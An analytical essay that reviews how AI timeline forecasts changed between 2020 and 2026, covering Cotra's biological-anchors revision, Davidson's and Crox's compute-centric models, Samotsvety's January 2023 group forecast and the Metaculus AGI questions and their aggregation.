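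Her fourth reason was that the 2020 model had treated spending, hardware and algorithms as separate trends. In reality, profitable AI products would attract investment, the investment would pay for research, and AI tools might do some of that research. This criticism is sound, but in 2022 there was little sign of such profitable products.

### The small share that was evidence

The observations could not have produced most of the change. Cotra had already given 80% to the assumption that deep learning would keep working as it scaled. If two years of continued progress had made her certain of it, which is a rough upper limit, her probability of TAI by 2036 would have risen from 15% to 18.75%, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Certainty would have raised her probability for 2050 more, from 50% to 62.5%, but two years of expected progress justify only a small step toward certainty, and Cotra called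 her gain in confidence modest.

She was much less sure what to do about the benchmarks. She could draw almost no near-term expectations from the biological anchors to compare with the results. She illustrated the problem by asking how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice for it over thousands of years. She had relied on forecasters for short-range predictions, and when those turned out too low, she shortened her timeline somewhat and said perhaps she should have shortened it more.

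The compute correction was based on facts, though mostly ones that were already true in 2020. Newer chips were about 2.5 times better value than Cotra's reference chip, large buyers paid about 2.5 times less than the public rental price, and developers had learned to use about 1.5 times as much of a chip's capacity. Together these make a factor of 9.4, which equals eight years of progress at Cotra's assumed rate for hardware alone. The correction shifts the model's forecast by much less, because spending and algorithms improve at the same time. Astral Codex Ten puts the model's combined growth at 3.6-fold a year, and at that rate the correction brings the date forward by less than two years. At the same rate, the thirty-two-fold saving from a one-second horizon brings it forward by 2.7 years. Both changes would have a larger effect in later decades, when Cotra expected spending to grow more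 slowly.

The weak commercialization of language models was one of two observations that favored a later date. It suggested either that the models were less impressive than Cotra had thought or that capable models were harder to turn into useful products. A commenter offered another explanation, that large companies were holding their models back for fear of a public relations disaster. ChatGPT's popularity a few months later fits that explanation fairly well, and it greatly weakened this reason for a later date.

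The other was DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been training large models on too little data. Cotra had assumed that the data a model needs grows as $N^{0.8}$, where $N$ is its number of parameters, but DeepMind found that it should grow in proportion to $N$. Several commenters were puzzled that a discovery about how to train models more efficiently should make TAI later. It does so only because Cotra fixed the size of the model first, by comparison with the brain, and then asked how much data a model of that size needs. Someone who instead fixes a level of performance and looks for the least compute needed to reach it should move the date earlier. One commenter thought it absurd to let the brain comparison outweigh the gain in training efficiency. That is a fair objection to the method, but it matters little to the 2022 forecast, since Cotra judged all the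 reasons for a later date to be much weaker than those for an earlier one.

### Bias in both directions

Cotra thought she might be revising her forecast too slowly. A bigger change to a published forecast would make her earlier judgment look worse, while keeping part of the original view would earn her some credit if it turned out to be right.

She also saw pressure to shorten her timelines too much. Most of her friends already had a gut feeling that TAI was near, and for many of them that belief justified a career in AI risk. The new forecast also made her own career choices look better. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, although most economists and machine learning researchers would probably have called them too short. She admitted that she had been less curious about their objections than she should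 have been, and that she spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI advanced quickly.

Her social circle is the more serious worry, because so much of the revision came out of conversation. Cotra thanked one person, the researcher Carl Shulman, for discussions behind three of her four most important reasons. An argument is no weaker for coming from a friend, but someone who hears clever arguments from only one side will drift toward that side whether or not it is right. These reasons also didn't rest on any experiment or benchmark that an outsider could check. None of this shows that the new forecast was wrong, and Cotra herself said she would not be surprised by further large movements.

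### A bump, a dip and a cliff

Cotra also put the chance of TAI by 2026 at about 10%. Commenters divided her probabilities by the number of years they covered and got an odd shape:

| Period | Probability of TAI | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to 2026 | 10% | about 2.5% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20% | 3.3% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15% | 3.75% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10% | 1% |

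The dip in the late 2020s was hard to defend. Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and was tempted to move the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028, but she warned that such intuitions change from day to day.

Cotra defended the drop in the yearly chance of TAI after 2040. She argued that spending on training runs was rising fast because it had started low, so each year of the boom brought a good chance of reaching TAI. If the boom failed to produce it, companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training sometime in the 2040s or 2050s and would struggle to keep increasing the amount, so the yearly chance would fall. The commenter who had raised the point agreed that growth would slow eventually, but replied that a drop this steep requires being quite sure the slowdown would come right around 2040. Anyone unsure of the date should spread the slowdown over many years, which gives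 a smoother curve.

The commenter was right, and this affects the size of the revision. Cotra's numbers imply that if TAI hasn't arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade. If that chance were 40%, her probability of TAI by 2050 would be 70% instead of 60%, and the likelihood ratio for 2050 would be 2.3 instead of 1.5.

### Her estimates after GPT-4

In November 2023, eight months after GPT-4's release, Cotra took part in a written dialogue with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. They discussed when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs then done fully remotely. Cotra's median was 13 years away, or about 2036, compared with 4 years for Kokotajlo and 40 for Erdil. All three had used GPT-4 and studied the same trends, so the new models had not brought specialists to agreement.

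The 2036 forecast is not directly comparable with the 2040 one because the target had changed again. Replacing nearly all remote workers resembles the demanding standard Cotra used in 2020, which she had dropped in 2022 for the easier one of automating AI research. If she still expected the easier milestone to come first, her forecast for it must have moved earlier by more than four years.

Her more recent forecasts cover single years and mostly appear on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In December 2024 she predicted that the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue would grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion within a year. It reached $30.5 billion, though the starting figure may have been too low. In the same exercise, she overestimated AI's scores on nearly every benchmark. In 2022, by contrast, benchmark results had exceeded expectations and commercial use had fallen short.

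In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave these probabilities for the end of the year:

| Milestone | Definition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Near-full automation of AI research | The leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25% | 10% |
| AI that outperforms top experts | It achieves ambitious long-term goals in any field better than the field's leading expert, at similar cost and speed | 5% |
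| Self-sufficient AI | If all humans died, the AI systems could maintain themselves and keep growing in number | 2.5% |

Cotra, by then at METR, also guessed that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raised the guess to more than 100 hours. It kept the chance of automating AI research in 2026 at 10%, which other forecasters had told Cotra was a little high. It described automation within three to five years as much more likely.

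That 10% can be compared with the 10% she gave in 2022 to TAI by 2026, since she then thought TAI would require automated AI research. If we spread the earlier 10% evenly up to the end of 2026, someone who reached January 2026 without TAI should have put the chance of it arriving that year at about 2.5%. Going from 2.5% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of more than 4, even though the 2026 definition is, if anything, harder to meet.

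## The compute model recalculated with measured growth rates

The input Cotra had got most wrong was the rate of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A faster rate was not among the seven reasons she gave in August 2022. Other researchers have since run a version of her model using measured growth in spending, hardware and algorithms. Their results suggest how far a compute-based forecast should have moved on measurements alone, though nobody can yet check her guess about how much compute a transformative system needs.

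### Letting AI speed up AI research

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, published an extended version of her model through Open Philanthropy in January 2023. It forecasts when AI could readily perform all cognitive tasks. "Readily" means that using AI would be profitable and that organizations could make the necessary changes within a year. The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. For the largest training run at any given time,

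$$E = A \times P \times M$$

where $A$ is the efficiency of the algorithms, $P$ is the number of operations a dollar buys, and $M$ is the money spent on the run.

In Cotra's model, algorithms and hardware improve at a fixed pace. In Davidson's, they improve faster when companies spend more on research, and AI gradually takes over part of that research. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, measured by what the tasks were worth in 2020. (Anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him.)

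If AI can do half the tasks in a research project, the human researchers can put all their time into the other half, which doubles the output. Companies can also run far more copies of the AI than there are researchers, which raises output further, but the human half still limits it. Davidson put the ceiling at about eight times the original output. Faster research makes the next training run more powerful, and the resulting AI automates more tasks.

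Davidson ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from ranges he thought plausible. Full automation arrived by 2043 in half the runs, before 2030 in a tenth, and after 2070 in a fifth. He calculated that Cotra's original model gives 2053 with the same compute requirements (her own headline estimate was about 2050). He estimated that AI's help with research shortened the timeline by about six years and that faster growth in spending shortened it by about two.

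The report came out soon after ChatGPT, but neither effect depends on how well any chatbot performs. The result doesn't independently confirm Cotra's shorter forecast, because Alexander (2023), in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, reports that she revised it partly because Davidson's work had convinced her. Some readers thought 2043 was too early. Kannegieter gave five arguments for later dates in a review that Davidson encouraged him to publish. Davidson himself noted that the model includes no delay between developing an AI system and putting it to work.

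### What the measured rates change

In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. A year later, Astral Codex Ten's retrospective made the recalculation better known, using somewhat different numbers.

| | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times (30%) | 3 times (200%) |
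| Effective compute, according to Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 times | **10.7 times** |
| Effective compute, according to Crox | 2.5 times | **about 12 times** |

Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. They ignored the possibility that training runs would last longer, and they badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Crox's 2.5 is the safer figure for the overall growth rate Davidson's model assumed, because it follows from the settings of the online version. Astral Codex Ten gives 3.6 for both forecasters together, but it also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical compute, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

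Cotra's middle estimate of the effective compute needed for a transformative system is roughly twelve factors of ten above GPT-3. In a simplified calculation where effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, that gap closes in $12/\log_{10} g$ years.

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} = 21.6 \text{ years} \qquad\qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} = 11.7 \text{ years}$$

Counting from 2020, the gap closes in about 2042 at the assumed growth rate and about 2032 at the measured one. Crox's rates give about 2050 and 2031, so the corrected dates are nearly the same, but the original error is larger with Crox's rates. At the assumed rates, the full models give later dates than this simple calculation because spending on a single training run can't keep multiplying for decades.

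According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers. Crox's own text shows that the growth rates account for only about half of that change. He started from the online version of the model, which put full automation in 2040, and changed two things:

| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | **late 2034** |
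| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The 2030 figure is the average of three scenarios that Crox then built by hand, with dates of 2026, 2027–28 and about 2035. He assumed that growth would slow in the later two.

Crox called the new growth rates uncontroversial and the lower compute requirement debatable. For the latter, he assumed that the best models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and he estimated their effective compute at about $10^{27}$ operations. He then used Davidson's framework to calculate that automating 100% of the tasks would take about $2 \times 10^{32}$ operations, compared with the $10^{36}$ Davidson had assumed.

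The weak point is the 2.5% estimate of how much of a researcher's job AI could do. Crox cited METR's finding that leading models scored about as well as human experts on research engineering tasks when both had roughly four hours. That shows the models could do useful work, but not what share of a researcher's job they could take over. Crox also reasoned that if AI did 1% of the job, researchers might pay about $500 a month for it, a figure that seemed to him, if anything, too low. He conceded that the true share could be 0.25% or 15%, and that either would move the date substantially.

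The measured growth rates account for the part of the revision from 2040 to late 2034. As of early 2025, that shortens the remaining time from 15 years to just under 10, or by about a third.

### One study of image classifiers

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. They rebuilt six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it performed as well as AlexNet, the 2012 model. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six, the compute needed halved about every 16 months. They also showed that commercial software for a standard set of optimization problems had doubled in speed every 13 months on the same hardware.

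Cotra then lengthened the halving time to about 30 months. She reasoned that many researchers had worked directly on the image benchmark, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, because no such model existed. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement.

These are sensible reasons, but there was also a reason to adjust the other way. The study measured how little compute researchers needed to repeat a result from 2012, which had become easy by 2019. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where more improvements are left to find. Cotra did say she expected many readers to want a different rate, and some to want a faster one.

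Her handling of the uncertainty is harder to defend than her choice of number. She treated the rate as a single fixed value, although she had relied mainly on one study and nearly doubled its result using her own judgment. Marius Hobbhahn, later of the evaluation group Apollo Research, made this criticism about two years after her report and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. If she had entered a range of rates, the model would have given early dates more probability. Instead, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of 2026.

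### What forecasters could have known, and when

The twelve-factor example can show how much of the error came from missing data. Here physical compute grows at the assumed rate throughout, and only the rate of algorithmic progress changes.

| Source of the rate | Compute needed halves every | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020 and Davidson in 2023 | 30 months | 21.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020, unadjusted | 16 months | 18.0 |
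| Epoch AI on image classifiers, available by January 2023 | 10 months | 14.9 |
| Epoch AI on language models, 2024 | about 7.6 months | 13.1 |

Using the measured growth of physical compute as well brings the last figure down to 11.7 years. The total error in this example is therefore 9.9 years. Cotra's adjustment to data she already had accounts for 3.6 of those years. Forecasters could have removed another 3.0 by January 2023 with Epoch AI's study of image classifiers. The other 3.3 came from the study of language models and from faster growth in physical compute.

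Davidson had little excuse for keeping Cotra's 30 months, which he called a conservative assumption. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he cited both the 16-month and the 10-month figures and added that progress on language models was, if anything, faster. He also wrote that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer, so anyone who took the existing measurements at face value at the time should have had a median between about 2038 and 2041, instead of 2043, without counting anything learned from ChatGPT.

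"Conservative" can mislead here because it suggests a margin of safety, as when an engineer overstates the load on a bridge. A forecaster who understates the speed of progress gets a later date, so anyone preparing for AGI has less time than they think.

Even the 200% figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI had few data points for language models, combined results from different tests, and could not separate better algorithms from better training data. Critics say its method exaggerates progress, and Crox used 50% a year in his most cautious scenario. Other errors may make the figure too low. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats older designs at large scale but does worse at small scale, so comparing small models would miss part of its benefit.

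### How much still depends on the compute requirement

The best growth data in the world can't tell anyone how much compute AGI needs. Davidson compared the two models at three different requirements:

| Operations needed with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{33}$ | 2043 | 2038 |
| $10^{36}$ | 2050 | 2044 |
| $10^{39}$ | 2062 | 2050 |

When he lowered the median requirement to $10^{31}$ in his simulations, the median date moved from 2043 to 2034, a bigger change than Crox got from the measured growth rates. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet before ChatGPT, changing each parameter to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030.

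Faster growth reduces how much an error in the estimated requirement shifts the forecast. Overestimating the requirement by a factor of ten delays the forecast date by two and a half years at growth of 2.5 times a year, and by 11 months at 12 times a year. The reduction was smaller in Crox's runs, where lowering the requirement made the date eight years earlier at the old rates and six years earlier at the new ones. This is probably partly because the model caps the share of the world's chips available for training.

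*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that we shouldn't be reassured that Cotra's dates barely change when all her anchors but the central one are dropped. Rough estimates often work because moderate errors partly cancel out. If five inputs are each wrong by a factor of two, the result will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five. But this doesn't help if one of the inputs is meaningless. Over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AGI. The post compares Alexander's argument that the extreme anchors cancel out to a minister defending an economist's growth forecast for next year, which allows for both the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens, by saying that those two cancel out.

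The post admits that the comparison is unfair, but its reasoning is sound. If the extremes cancel, the forecast depends on the central anchor, and the cancellation is no evidence that this anchor is right. Alexander defends the central anchor because it fits AI's progress since 2020 and how far AI still seems to have to go, though he grants that this may have been luck.

### Enough freedom to fit any answer?

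Davidson's model has 16 main parameters and 50 additional ones. In 2023 Alexander suspected that forecasts like this one end up matching what informed people already believe. This can happen without any cheating, because forecasters recheck their inputs when a result looks strange but stop checking when it looks reasonable. Davidson's date of 2043 was close to the common view at the time, and Crox's date of 2030 was close to the common view when Alexander wrote about it in 2026.

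Older forecasts based on the brain's computing power differ by as much as 30 years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 to predict it in 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each used it to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

By 2026 Alexander had become less suspicious, at least of Cotra. Her main error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, and he pointed out that she had almost no studies to choose from. He argued that even if she had adjusted the result of the one study she used upward, her date would still have been much too late. So she didn't pick a convenient study, but she had plenty of freedom in her other assumptions. In 2022 she moved her median by ten years without changing the rate of algorithmic progress. But she did so before ChatGPT changed the general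 mood, so she can't have been following that change.

The suspicion is much weaker for the growth rates than for the compute requirement. Crox did not choose Epoch AI's measurements to suit a date, and they bring the model's forecast forward only to late 2034. The remaining shift to 2030 depends mostly on his estimate of what AI could already automate, which leaves a forecaster far more room to arrive at a popular answer.

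The model may also have come close to current forecasts partly for the wrong reason. Cotra's measure of training compute does not capture the gains from reasoning models, which developers began releasing in 2024. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* estimates that GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter on the post replied that longer reasoning had added roughly two years of progress at almost no extra cost, but that extending it further soon costs more than hiring a person. If so, longer reasoning was mostly a one-time gain, and further progress still depends largely on training compute.

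## The Samotsvety forecasters' update of January 2023

Each member of Samotsvety wrote down how likely AGI was by certain years, and the group averaged the answers. They had no formula like the ones Cotra and Davidson used to calculate dates from estimates of compute. The main reason to take the result seriously is that the members had forecast other things well.

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on the forecasting platform now called INFER. According to the group's *Team achievements*, they won the platform's team competition in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 they scored −3.259 (lower is better) and the runners-up scored −0.889. They later invited others with strong records. Twelve members have published scores from another platform, Good Judgment Open. Their errors, measured as the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, were 18% to 37%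 below the median forecaster's.

Yagudin and colleagues pointed out that most of those questions were about geopolitics and technology and resolved within a year. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice organization, warns that skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to distant and radically new ones. A reader asked whether the group also made one-year forecasts about AI, which would have tested its skill in this field. Yagudin replied that he had recorded some loose expectations about the next generation of language models but did not intend to post them. Those notes could have shown how far he had anticipated GPT-4.

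### From 32% to about even odds

Samotsvety published its earlier forecast on 9 September 2022. It met again on 21 January 2023 because Epoch AI wanted current numbers for a literature review.

| | September 2022 | January 2023 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | not asked | 31% | |
| AGI by late 2042 | 32% | about 50% | **2.1** |
| AGI by 2050 | not asked | 63% | |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 81% | **1.6** |
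| Average median year | not asked | 2041 | |
| Number of forecasters | 11 | 8 | |

The September question asked about "the next 20 years", which the January post reads as late 2042. Nobody gave a probability for 2042 in January, but an average median year of 2041 suggests about 50%. The ratios are then

$$\frac{0.50/0.50}{0.32/0.68} = 2.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.81/0.19}{0.73/0.27} = 1.6$$

If we instead draw straight lines between each member's stated probabilities, the average for 2042 is 52% and the ratio is 2.3. The group also switched to simple averages in January, after dropping the highest and lowest answers and taking the geometric mean of the odds in September. The switch makes little difference, since September's method gives 82% for 2100 when applied to January's answers.

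Yagudin and colleagues described the September numbers as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That is fair for 2100 but understates the change for 2042, since the group went from thinking AGI by that year unlikely to thinking it about as likely as not. Epoch AI called the new timelines "significantly shorter". The September survey did not ask for a median year, but if the yearly chance of AGI was constant between 2042 and 2100, its numbers imply a median around 2060. The median would then have moved about 20 years earlier in four and a half months, and the time remaining until it would have halved.

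Two of the eight members had little room to raise their forecasts for 2100. They put the chance that AGI would ever arrive at only 80% to 90%, because some other catastrophe might come first, and they had already given 78% and 80% for 2100. Epoch AI's table shows 89% for that year, above the members' own average of 81%, probably in part because the curves Epoch uses must eventually reach 100%. Comparing September's 73% with 89% instead of 81% gives a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 1.6.

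### A different question

In September the FTX Foundation had asked for the forecast and supplied the economic definition. The cheap AI that its Future Fund had in mind could do any job a person can do for $25 an hour or less. By January the group had replaced this definition with the adversarial Turing test. (80,000 Hours lists the January forecast under Metaculus's definition, which includes robotics. Samotsvety's test did not require any.)

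Standing up to questioning looks easier than doing every job cheaply, so a member could have given an earlier date in January without having changed their mind. The September survey gives some indication of how much such differences matter. In that survey, the same 11 people gave aggregate forecasts of 73% for AGI by 2100 and 81% for transformative AI by 2100 assuming no catastrophe came first. The eight-point difference between these forecasts, which had different targets and conditions, is as large as the whole rise for 2100 between September and January. There is no similar check for 2042, where the rise was much larger.

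Under Yagudin and colleagues' post, a commenter called aogara objected to forecasting when an AI would pass the Turing test. aogara argued that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world, and that an AI that passed might have little economic effect, because of regulation or because it cost more than human workers. aogara would have preferred forecasts of economic growth, of the risk of human extinction, or of the first year in which world energy use is more than 30% higher than in any earlier year.

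Yagudin answered that members had been told to follow the spirit of the definition. Sempere added that GDP misses much of the value that technology creates, such as Wikipedia's. aogara accepted that people can refer to a concept they can't define, but thought this one doesn't work because AI's economic effects and its dangers could arrive at different times.

The instruction to follow the spirit rules out silly edge cases, but it also lets each member use their own idea of AGI, so some of the disagreement among the eight may be about what the word means. September's definition was already close to the economic measure that aogara wanted. If the group had asked September's question again alongside the new one, we would know how much its members had changed their minds.

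### Eight forecasters and their average

The members' median years were 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060. The average was 2041, although no member's median fell between 2039 and 2050, and without the 2060 answer it would be 2039. If the eight were a random sample of similar forecasters, their average would be uncertain by seven or eight years in either direction. They were not a random sample, so that range understates the uncertainty.

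The post gives a 95% interval of 2024 to 2059 for the median year. This interval describes how widely the members' medians were spread, assuming they follow a bell curve. It is not the period in which the group was 95% sure AGI would arrive. The medians don't follow a bell curve, and for the year by which AGI is 90% likely, the same formula gives an interval that starts in 2008, 15 years before the post.

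Each member was much less certain than the spread of medians suggests. On average, they gave AGI a 10% chance by 2026 and a 90% chance by 2164. They agreed more about the near future, with probabilities for 2030 between 20% and 40%. These probabilities depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The group thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly a fifth more likely without such a crisis, which would raise the probability from 31% to about 37%.

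In the discussion under Samotsvety's September post, Lifland gave an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100 but said more thought could move his estimate to anywhere between 60% and 90%. He warned readers not to overestimate the precision of the group's numbers.

### The group's reasons

Yagudin and colleagues said members had used the extra months to think, including about whether they had mostly heard one side of the argument. In a skeptical essay of January 2023, Nuño Sempere quoted one of the group's conversations about this, in which a member compared the case for AI risk with Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than refuting it, so its defenders will seem to have the better arguments whether or not they are right. Similarly, people who find AI risk absurd seldom spend years writing rebuttals.

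Sempere found the argument powerful, but other members disagreed. On its own, the argument should move a forecaster's dates later. It could explain earlier dates only if members decided they had been discounting the arguments for short timelines too heavily. Lifland, at least, had applied such a discount in 2021.

The members also put less weight on simple historical priors, such as Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed to happen in $n$ years, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next $m$ years as

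$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

AI became a research field in 1956. Counting every year from then through 2022 as a failure gives $n = 67$, so the rule gives AGI an 11% chance of arriving by 2030, 23% by 2042 and 53% by 2100. The rule assumes researchers had a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high. Davidson had corrected for this in an earlier report on "semi-informative priors", and Epoch AI lists the result as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

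Some members still gave such figures substantial weight in January, but the group had moved toward imagining AI progress year by year and asking what might slow it down. A change in method like this can shift a forecast a long way without any new facts. A member who gave half their weight to Davidson's 11% for 2050 and half to a year-by-year estimate of 75% would forecast 43%. Cutting the weight on Davidson's figure to a fifth would raise the forecast to 62%, the same change that evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.2 would produce. The group's revision for 2042 was about that size.

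The post does not explain why members came to trust the priors less. Dropping a crude prior is reasonable once you have something better, but these priors were just as crude in September. There was also no agreed weight to move toward. When Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted five published models, one gave Davidson's priors a weight of 50% and another gave them 8%.

Only the remaining reason involved new facts about the world. Members had spent a lot of time using the latest systems, had seen other people build new applications on them, and knew that Microsoft was discussing another investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI. ChatGPT was only a small advance in capability, so the stronger new evidence concerned demand and investment.

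News of this kind can easily move a forecast too far. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* (2023), by a member of Samotsvety, describes how INFER's users reacted when Myanmar's junta published new election rules and announced plans to test voting machines. Within a month, they raised their probability of national elections in 2023 from 35% to 58%, a likelihood ratio of 2.6. By December the probability was roughly zero. The author chose this case to illustrate a mistake, so it can't show that Samotsvety made the same one. But the Microsoft talks, like the junta's announcements, were a real step toward an event that still depended on much else.

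### Who took part

Yagudin and colleagues acknowledged that people who think AI is important are more likely to spend an afternoon forecasting it, but said that almost the same people had taken part in September. If so, self-selection affected both forecasts, and it better explains Samotsvety's early dates than the shift to even earlier ones. It could still have contributed to the shift, because at least three of September's 11 forecasters did not take part in January. If those three were skeptics, their absence would have raised the average probability even if nobody had changed their mind.

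The September survey partly tests whether involvement in effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk a high priority, influenced the forecasts. Samotsvety calculated separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the group. They put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 26%, compared with 32% for the whole group, and the chance by 2100 at 77%, compared with 73%. Involvement was therefore associated with somewhat earlier dates but not with greater confidence that AGI would arrive this century.

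Five people are too few to settle the matter, and all had chosen to join a group that spent weeks discussing a report on AI risk. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares Samotsvety's 31% for 2030 with about 1% from the XPT's superforecasters, who were not selected for an interest in AI. The two groups used different definitions, but that is hardly enough to explain a gap this large.

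### Forecasts after GPT-4

The index of posts on Samotsvety's website lists no AGI forecast later than January 2023. In October 2024, seven members forecast the risk of catastrophes over the next ten years, but for AGI dates Samotsvety (2024) referred readers to the January post. One of the seven mentioned a chance of about 40% that superintelligence would arrive within the decade. The January answers imply an average of about 39% by 2034 for AGI, which is easier to reach than superintelligence. That member therefore expected faster progress than the group had on average, but may have done so all along.

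Lifland now works on AI timelines at the AI Futures Project, whose *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects a series of his published personal forecasts. The later figures are for an AI at least as good as the top human experts at nearly all cognitive work, which is a stricter standard than Samotsvety's.

| Date of forecast | Lifland's median year | Main reasons he gives |
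|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Surprising scores on MATH and MMLU |
| **January 2024** | **2038** | Probably GPT-4 and Cotra's update |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | An early version of his group's model, and better results on research engineering tasks |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
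| January 2026 | 2035 | A new model |

Lifland's median forecast moved 12 years earlier between July 2022 and January 2024, and the remaining time halved from 28 years to 14. This is the closest we have to Samotsvety forecasts from before and after GPT-4, but it comes from one person and covers 18 months. Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he changed his mind, so his mention of GPT-4 is a guess made two years later.

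## The Metaculus community's forecasts, 2020 to 2026

Lifland's forecasts from before and after GPT-4 were made 18 months apart. Metaculus users can update theirs on any day, so we know what they expected a month before ChatGPT's release and nine days after it. In the spring of 2022, they had already moved their AGI dates much earlier, and ChatGPT made little difference at first.

### What the two questions require

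In January 2020 Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, asked for the date of the first "weakly general" AI system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the conditions, all of which a typical college graduate could easily meet. The system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges mistake for a person in a text conversation;
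- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

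A single system rather than four programs joined together has to do all of this, so it should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for instance, or name the objects in the game.

A credible statement by the developers that their system could meet the conditions is enough, without a public test. If people dispute the statement, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote. The answer is the date on which somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which may already have passed when the question is settled.

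The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists its conditions as of March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who ask questions designed to expose the machine. It must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average at least 90% across MMLU benchmark subjects, and solve interview-level programming problems. Longterm Wiki also records an older wording that required at least 75% in every MMLU subject in addition to the 90% average, so the conditions have become slightly easier to meet.

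The model car requirement would exclude an AI that could do all office work but not control a robot. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because robotics lags behind other parts of AI.

### How a few dozen people can move the median

The date that Metaculus displays is the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. To calculate it, Metaculus ranks everyone's latest forecast from oldest to newest. The forecast in position $k$ gets the weight

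$$w_k \propto e^{\sqrt{k}}$$

If 298 people have answered a question and 18 more join, the newcomers are 6% of the forecasters but have 42% of the weight. In one week of spring 2022, the weak-AGI question had 298 forecasters and received nearly as many new forecasts as in this example, and its median moved from 2043 to 2039.

The number of forecasters on that question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. With 354 forecasters, the latest 70 forecasts carry 87% of the weight, so the community prediction mostly reflected the views of the last 70 people to submit a forecast, whether they were newcomers or long-standing users revising their answers.

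### Both series, as people recorded them

Saved copies of Metaculus's pages, including Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, supply most values from the end of 2024 onward. Older values survive mainly because somebody wrote them down. A blog post, *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), logged the weak-AGI date eight times that year. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, noted both dates ten days after GPT-4's release. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from around the same time, also gave the dates from a year earlier. The values for 31 October 2022 come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

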